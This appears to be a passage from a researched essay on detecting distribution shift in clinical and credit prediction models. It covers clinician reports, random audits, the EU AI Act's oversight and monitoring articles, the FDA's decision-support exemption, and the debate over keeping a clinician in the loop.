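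Doctors and nurses can also report problems before any chart signals them, and Finlayson and colleagues urge them to do so in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. Their main example is a sepsis alert at the University of Michigan, which a committee switched off in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. Nurses had reported an untenable rise in alerts, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, which is good evidence that clinicians can notice a shift quickly. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later examined the same model elsewhere in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. According to Fierce Healthcare, daily alerts across the 24 hospitals rose by 43% in the three weeks after the first COVID-19 case while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

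But the nurses reported the number of alerts, which is itself a count over many patients. It is less clear how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues say that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues, quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*, note that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that clinicians report unusual patients and changes in practice while a committee monitors accuracy and calibration. They also want the committee to make reporting easy and tell clinicians what it did about their concerns.

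### Reviewing a random sample

Overrides and reports reveal only the errors that somebody noticed, so they become less useful if reviewers start to agree with the model's mistakes. Suppose the share of wrong recommendations doubles from 10% to 20%, but doctors have come to rely on the model and now catch a quarter of its errors instead of half. The override rate stays at 5% of all recommendations.

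*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms. To limit this influence, the hospital can have clinicians review a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's verdict.

Abou Mrad and colleagues focus mainly on AI judges, models that grade the text other models write. One company's software drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week, far more than clinicians can check. But across eight designs, the judges were barely better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. So a judge might approve a note that omits the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns.

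The paper recommends that clinicians review a random sample of the notes that the judge did not flag. If notes on which clinicians and the judge disagree are reviewed further, some on which they agree should be too, because both may have made the same mistake. The hospital should analyse samples of high-risk cases separately, since these will probably contain more errors than ordinary notes.

A random sample can estimate how common errors are, but the sample must be large if the errors are rare. If clinicians find no serious errors in 300 random notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At a million notes a week, that would be 10,000 with serious errors each week.

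Abou Mrad and colleagues also propose using a CUSUM to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge. A rise could mean that the judge has changed, that the model writing the notes has changed, or that the hospital is seeing different patients. The hospital can check whether the judge has changed by having it regrade old notes and comparing the new grades with the original ones. Clinicians also disagree among themselves, which makes the results harder to interpret. When three urologists reviewed an AI auditor's warnings about 124 consultations, they reached only slight to fair agreement on which warnings mattered.

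### Oversight of outputs and oversight of systems

Someone has to collect this evidence and act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes at least three layers of human oversight. In real-time oversight, a person checks individual outputs and can stop or change them, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report. In systemic oversight, people monitor the system over many cases and can retrain it, redesign it or change how staff use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

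The layers need different information and powers. A radiologist can correct a report but usually can't retrain the model, and a developer who sees that the model's errors have increased can't correct today's report in time. Gaube and colleagues stress that an organisation must assign each task to particular people, train them and give them enough time. They warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A hospital would put a doctor in that position if it expected her to notice a gradual shift from her own patients.

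The framework comes from a 2025 seminar of researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields. It is a proposal, so it doesn't show how much harm this division of labour would prevent. Many medical AI tools seem to lack the systemic layer. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

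### Where monitoring fails

Small hospitals may have too few patients for any chart to help. Hubig and colleagues give the example of a hospital that treats seven premature babies a year, each with a 1.25% risk of needing surgery for a serious bowel disease. In 92% of years, none of the seven would need it. If the odds doubled, that would still be true in 84% of years. By contrast, in simulations of a hospital with 105 patients a year and an outcome rate of about 19%, a chart detected a tripling of the odds 99% of the time.

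Small hospitals could pool their data, and Davis and colleagues suggest doing so through existing networks for sharing health records. But the average across hospitals can hide a problem at one of them. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a newer version of the Michigan sepsis model on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the researchers advise hospitals to test it on their own patients.

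The same problem arises with small groups of patients in a large hospital. Suppose the risk doubles from 10% to 20%, but only for a group that makes up 5% of the hospital's 400 patients a month. The overall rate rises to 10.5%, which would take about four and a half years to detect by the 20-to-1 calculation. A separate CUSUM for the group, with a limit of 5, would detect the change in about five months, but only if the hospital had already set one up.

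Adding charts for more groups and models causes more false alarms. If a hospital ran 100 charts that each had one false alarm a year, staff would investigate about two a week. They might start to ignore the alarms, as clinicians do with alerts that are usually wrong. Raising the control limits would reduce false alarms, but it would delay detection most in the smallest groups, where detection is already slow. Tests that compare old and new inputs don't need outcomes, so they can give an earlier warning, but they miss pure concept shift and often detect harmless changes.

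Missing outcomes can also distort a chart. Vanderbilt's records don't include readmissions to other hospitals, so its readmission figures may be too low. If more patients started going elsewhere, the model would appear to overestimate risk even though their health hadn't changed.

Finally, a hospital that detects a shift may be unable to correct for it. Davis and colleagues note that licences for commercial models can forbid a hospital to recalibrate or retrain them. The hospital may then have to wait for the vendor or switch the model off, as Michigan did. Kellogg and colleagues warn that switching off a language model could be difficult if staff have lost the skills to work without it, and recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI.

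## Laws that rely on a person reviewing each output

The law partly determines how hospitals and lenders oversee prediction models. The European Union's AI Act requires both human oversight and monitoring over time. American law exempts some medical software from regulation as a medical device, partly because a doctor can review the basis for each recommendation. The American exemption relies much more on case-by-case review than the EU rules do.

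### Oversight and monitoring in the EU AI Act

The Act's main requirements cover "high-risk" systems, which include systems for credit scoring and many used in medicine. Some duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 deals with human oversight. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design and supply a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can:

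- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor its operation
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output in any particular situation
- stop the system.

Monitoring here includes detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A reviewer can spot some anomalies in a single case, such as a mammogram reminder for a baby boy, but can rarely detect a change in performance from one case.

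Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to review cases one at a time. A hospital could give the job to a committee that studies monthly charts, which would fit the wording about performance better than a doctor at the bedside would. The article requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

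The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the version that the EU adopted in 2024, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and make sure that any input data they control are sufficiently representative for its purpose. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

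Article 72 requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. This is the Act's clearest requirement for population monitoring.

| Duty | Can someone meet it one case at a time? |
|---|---|
| Override an output (Article 14) | Yes |
| Interpret an output correctly (Article 14) | Partly. A doctor can know what a 10% risk means without knowing whether 10% is still right |
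| Detect anomalies and unexpected performance (Article 14) | Anomalies often, changes in performance rarely |
| Stop the system (Article 14) | One person can do it, but knowing when to do it may take evidence from many cases |
| Use representative input data (Article 26) | No |
| Monitor the system's operation (Article 26) | Only for obvious faults |
| Analyse performance over the system's lifetime (Article 72) | No |

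Deployers must monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so a hospital whose instructions never mention calibration might reasonably conclude that it needn't check calibration. Under Article 72, the provider's data may come from deployers, but neither that article nor the deployer's monitoring duty explicitly requires a hospital to send the provider its patients' outcomes. Without those outcomes, a provider can track inputs and outputs but will miss a pure concept shift.

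The Act also requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months couldn't use them to check predictions of one-year survival. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of their existing records, and they meet the monitoring duty by complying with financial law on internal governance. How well the Act protects borrowers from an outdated scorecard therefore depends largely on what that law requires.

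Authorities will need a way to check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how effective the overseers are. A tester might plant wrong outputs among correct ones and count how many the reviewers catch, but this would measure only whether they can catch errors in single cases. To learn whether they would notice a shift, the tester would have to make a model slightly worse over a long run of cases and see whether anyone reported the change.

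Advice to hospitals can also focus on single outputs. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, describes oversight as staff recognising unreliable or inappropriate outputs, such as an unexpected result from a diagnostic tool. It recommends displays that explain the outputs and a set procedure for overriding them. These measures may help staff deal with an odd result, but after many distribution shifts each result looks ordinary on its own.

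### When the EU rules apply

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet because an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems, including those that assess credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

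It is less clear whether Article 72 is also postponed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, including Articles 14 and 26. It sets no new date for Chapter IX, which contains Article 72. However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so Article 72 probably has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, which leaves providers of credit models three months to use it.

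The high-risk rules cover a system that was already in use when they began to apply only if its design later changes significantly. Suppose a bank starts using a new scorecard in November 2027 and never alters it. The bank's borrowers may change a great deal over the next ten years, but a distribution shift is not a change in design, so the scorecard could become badly outdated without ever being covered. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, because their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

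### The American exemption for software that a doctor can check

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that doesn't bind companies or courts. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

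The transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) lists four conditions that software must meet to qualify. It must not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors. It must work with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a finished test result. It must support a health professional's decision without dictating it. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the software is not meant to be the main basis for their decision about an individual patient.

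The FDA recommends meeting the last condition by stating the intended patients, the inputs and the general method in the software or its labelling. Doctors should also get the results of validation studies and a description of the original data, so that they can judge whether the data represent their own patients. For each patient, the software should display relevant unknowns, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

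The January 2026 changes particularly affect risk models. The 2022 guidance said that software giving a risk score for a specific disease was a device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA has deleted this statement. The agency now lists several risk scores for which it intends to use "enforcement discretion", meaning that they still count as devices but it doesn't plan to enforce the rules for them. One predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Another, in the Innolitics transcript, estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome much of the new guidance but warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly.

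### What an independent review could reveal

A doctor who sees a risk of 10% from the cardiovascular score can check that the blood pressure is right and that the patient has stopped smoking. If the software has received a wrong value and displays it, she may catch the error, as some Allegheny screeners might have done if they had seen the false zeros.

She can also read about the original data. If the developers used only patients over 60 and she runs a clinic for young adults, she has good reason to suspect a covariate shift before seeing any outcomes. This is a strength of the FDA's approach. But she would be comparing the developers' population with her clinic's, and an individual patient's file would add little.

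A concept shift is much harder for her to find. Perhaps better treatment has halved the risk for people with this patient's record. His blood pressure, the description of the method and the results of the old validation study are all the same as they would have been without that change. To learn that the predicted risk of 10% should now be 5%, she would need recent figures comparing predictions with outcomes, which the FDA's list of recommended information doesn't include.

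The exemption also favours predictions that are slow to check. The FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review its basis. A version of the cardiovascular score that covered only the next 24 hours would therefore remain under the agency's oversight, although a hospital could compare its predictions with outcomes the next day. Doctors have plenty of time to review the lung-transplant score, but a hospital has to wait up to a year for each outcome.

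Detecting a rise in the one-year death rate from 10% to 20% would take about 68 outcomes, the same number as for the surgical patients. A centre that does 40 lung transplants a year would need 20 months to do that many transplants and another year to learn the last results. Doctors would have ample time to review each of those predictions.

### Reports of single incidents

The FDA also collects reports of harm and malfunction involving devices already in use. These reports can reveal a gross fault, such as software that attaches one patient's result to another patient's file, but are much less likely to reveal that a model has drifted.

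For example, a hospital might give a preventive drug to surgical patients when a model estimates their risk of a complication to be at least 15%. The drug halves the risk. Each month the model estimates a 10% risk for 400 patients, so they don't get the drug, but their true risk has risen to 20%. Each month 80 of them have the complication, compared with 40 if they had all received the drug.

The outdated estimates therefore lead to 40 avoidable complications a month, but nobody can tell which 40 of the 80 they are. Each of the 80 files shows a 10% estimate followed by a complication. The hospital would expect 40 such files a month even if the model worked perfectly, so no single file gives a doctor reason to report a malfunction.

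Babic and colleagues found that the FDA's reporting system has no place to record such a pattern. Even if doctors reported all 80 complications, the FDA would still need to know how many patients had received a 10% estimate. Without that number, a rise in reports might only mean that more hospitals had bought the software.

The EU's duty to report serious incidents has the same limitation, although Article 72 separately requires performance analysis. The United States requires no device reports for software outside the legal definition of a device. The FDA's enforcement discretion presumably covers reports about the risk scores on its list, so drift in those scores could escape even this limited check.

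### The dispute over the clinician in the loop

An AI tool flags a lump in a patient's thyroid as probably cancerous, but the doctor doing the ultrasound thinks it is a harmless cyst. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue against relying on doctors to catch AI errors. If the doctor accepts the output, the patient may have unnecessary and harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she must document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the tool is right.

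Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. It assumes that doctors who are already short of time and attention can reliably detect errors in complex software. They describe the law somewhat too broadly when they say that the EU recommends that clinicians approve outputs before use. Article 14 requires that people be able to override an output, which is a weaker demand. But a hospital may well find it easiest to comply by asking a doctor to approve every output.

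The thyroid case also matters for population monitoring. If the extra work and the risk of blame lead doctors to accept outputs they doubt, a hospital that counts overrides will underestimate how often doctors disagree with the tool.

An earlier commentary by Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, makes a similar case against depending on vigilance and suggests ways to design AI tools that support it. One reason vigilance fails, according to AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, is that people checking a system that rarely makes mistakes become less vigilant and may miss the few that occur. A doctor who sees four outputs a month from a tool that is wrong once in 200 cases will see an error about once every four years. A model that worked very well before a shift may therefore have the least attentive reviewers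 when it starts to fail.

The law professor Nicholson Price goes further and asks what should replace the doctor's check. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), he divides oversight among national bodies, hospitals and individual clinicians, and argues that clinicians are poorly prepared for the large share left to them. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* recounts one of his examples, a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease.

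A radiologist at a second hospital could have corrected many of that model's errors, because she can read an X-ray herself. Price objects partly because there is often no such person. In an interview with Michigan Law, he points out that AI could bring specialist care to places without specialists. If an eye-disease tool is safe only when an ophthalmologist checks its answers, it loses most of its value in those places.

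For the near future, Price wants hospitals to tell clinicians exactly what they should do. Explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking that the result is accurate, and each needs its own training and time. He also wants someone to monitor how well the clinician and the AI perform together. In the longer run, he proposes that regulators test AI tools with minimal help from clinicians, and that experts audit random samples of the output once the tools are in use.

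The audits are the part of this plan that could reveal a distribution shift, but for a risk score, the auditors would have to follow the sampled patients until they knew the outcomes. No matter how little help the tool gets, a test before approval shows only how it performs on one set of patients at one time.

Other critics doubt that human correction improves accuracy at all. Medical Economics reports on a *JAMA* essay arguing that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than the two together, so doctors who try to correct it are likely to make the results worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems already outperform doctors who have access to them on some complex reasoning tasks, though such tasks are only part of medical practice.

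The argument in *JAMA* depends on the AI being consistently better, and a distribution shift can end that advantage. A hospital that had removed its reviewers would have no overrides to count, so it would need outcomes or random audits to learn that the advantage was gone. This supports having some people judge cases independently, but they don't need to review every case.

### The case for keeping a reviewer

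The best reasons for keeping case-by-case review, such as making somebody answerable for each decision, have little to do with detecting shifts. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* reports on interviews and focus groups in the United Kingdom. Most participants agreed that clinicians should bear the final responsibility for what happens to patients, but they disagreed about how much the developers and the hospital should share it. One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked how much of the blame for bad AI advice should fall on the developers.

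A patient who is refused an operation can ask a doctor to explain the decision and reconsider it. That is valuable even if the doctor can't tell whether the model's calibration has drifted, but it would be unfair to blame her for drift she couldn't detect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 papers, says that holding the clinician responsible can become a default legal position that doesn't itself prevent failures.

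Reviewers can also use facts that the model lacks to correct wrong outputs, as in Allegheny County, and report absurd ones, as in Boston. Population monitoring can't replace this, because a chart that reveals a problem after a week is too late to help a patient who has already received a wrong dose.

Review works only under certain conditions, however. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. These requirements are sensible for correcting single cases, but a doctor could meet all four and still miss a doubled risk, because they don't include learning what happened to her patients afterwards.

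Some harms may also be spread too thinly for any reviewer to notice. *Who's really in the loop?*, a paper in *The Lancet*, argues that human review is more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection, partly because a single, supposedly neutral reviewer can miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. For instance, a model may become worse only for older immigrant women, and each doctor may see just one or two of them a year.

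### Who monitors in practice

In many American hospitals, nobody is clearly responsible for checking whether a model still works. The interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* found that many people each held part of this responsibility and passed it on to others. It attributes the problem to institutions that reward innovation more than maintenance and have little incentive to build systems for finding harm.

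A legal scholar in the study described how hard it is to prove that an AI model harmed a patient. Patients are already ill when they arrive, so a bad result might come from the illness, the doctor or the model. If a model was wrong for a patient because its developers had too little data on their ethnic group, the scholar expected the error to be hard to catch without good data systems that reveal the pattern.

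Survey figures also suggest that monitoring is patchy. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Fewer than half of those checked continuously for drift, which is fewer than three in ten hospitals in the sample. Researchers may not be giving the problem enough attention either. Of the 140 papers in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 24 proposed making AI explainable and 11 proposed ways to contest or override it, but only six proposed continuing checks for a decline in performance.

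It is also uncertain how well monitoring works once a hospital sets it up. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinical use, found little direct evidence about live monitoring and describes its own recommendations as an untested synthesis. The theoretical case for monitoring is strong, and the hospital alerts and subprime loans support it, but few studies have measured how many patients it has protected.

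Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* generally thought that hospitals and vendors should share the work of monitoring. Several wanted hospitals to do most of it because they have the primary duty of care, and one didn't trust vendors to assess their own products. Checking an AI's results takes radiologists' time and gives the vendor valuable information. Two of the radiologists thought hospitals should get something in return, such as a discount or paid research time. Article 72 will make EU providers responsible for analysing such information, but it doesn't specify who should pay hospitals to collect it.
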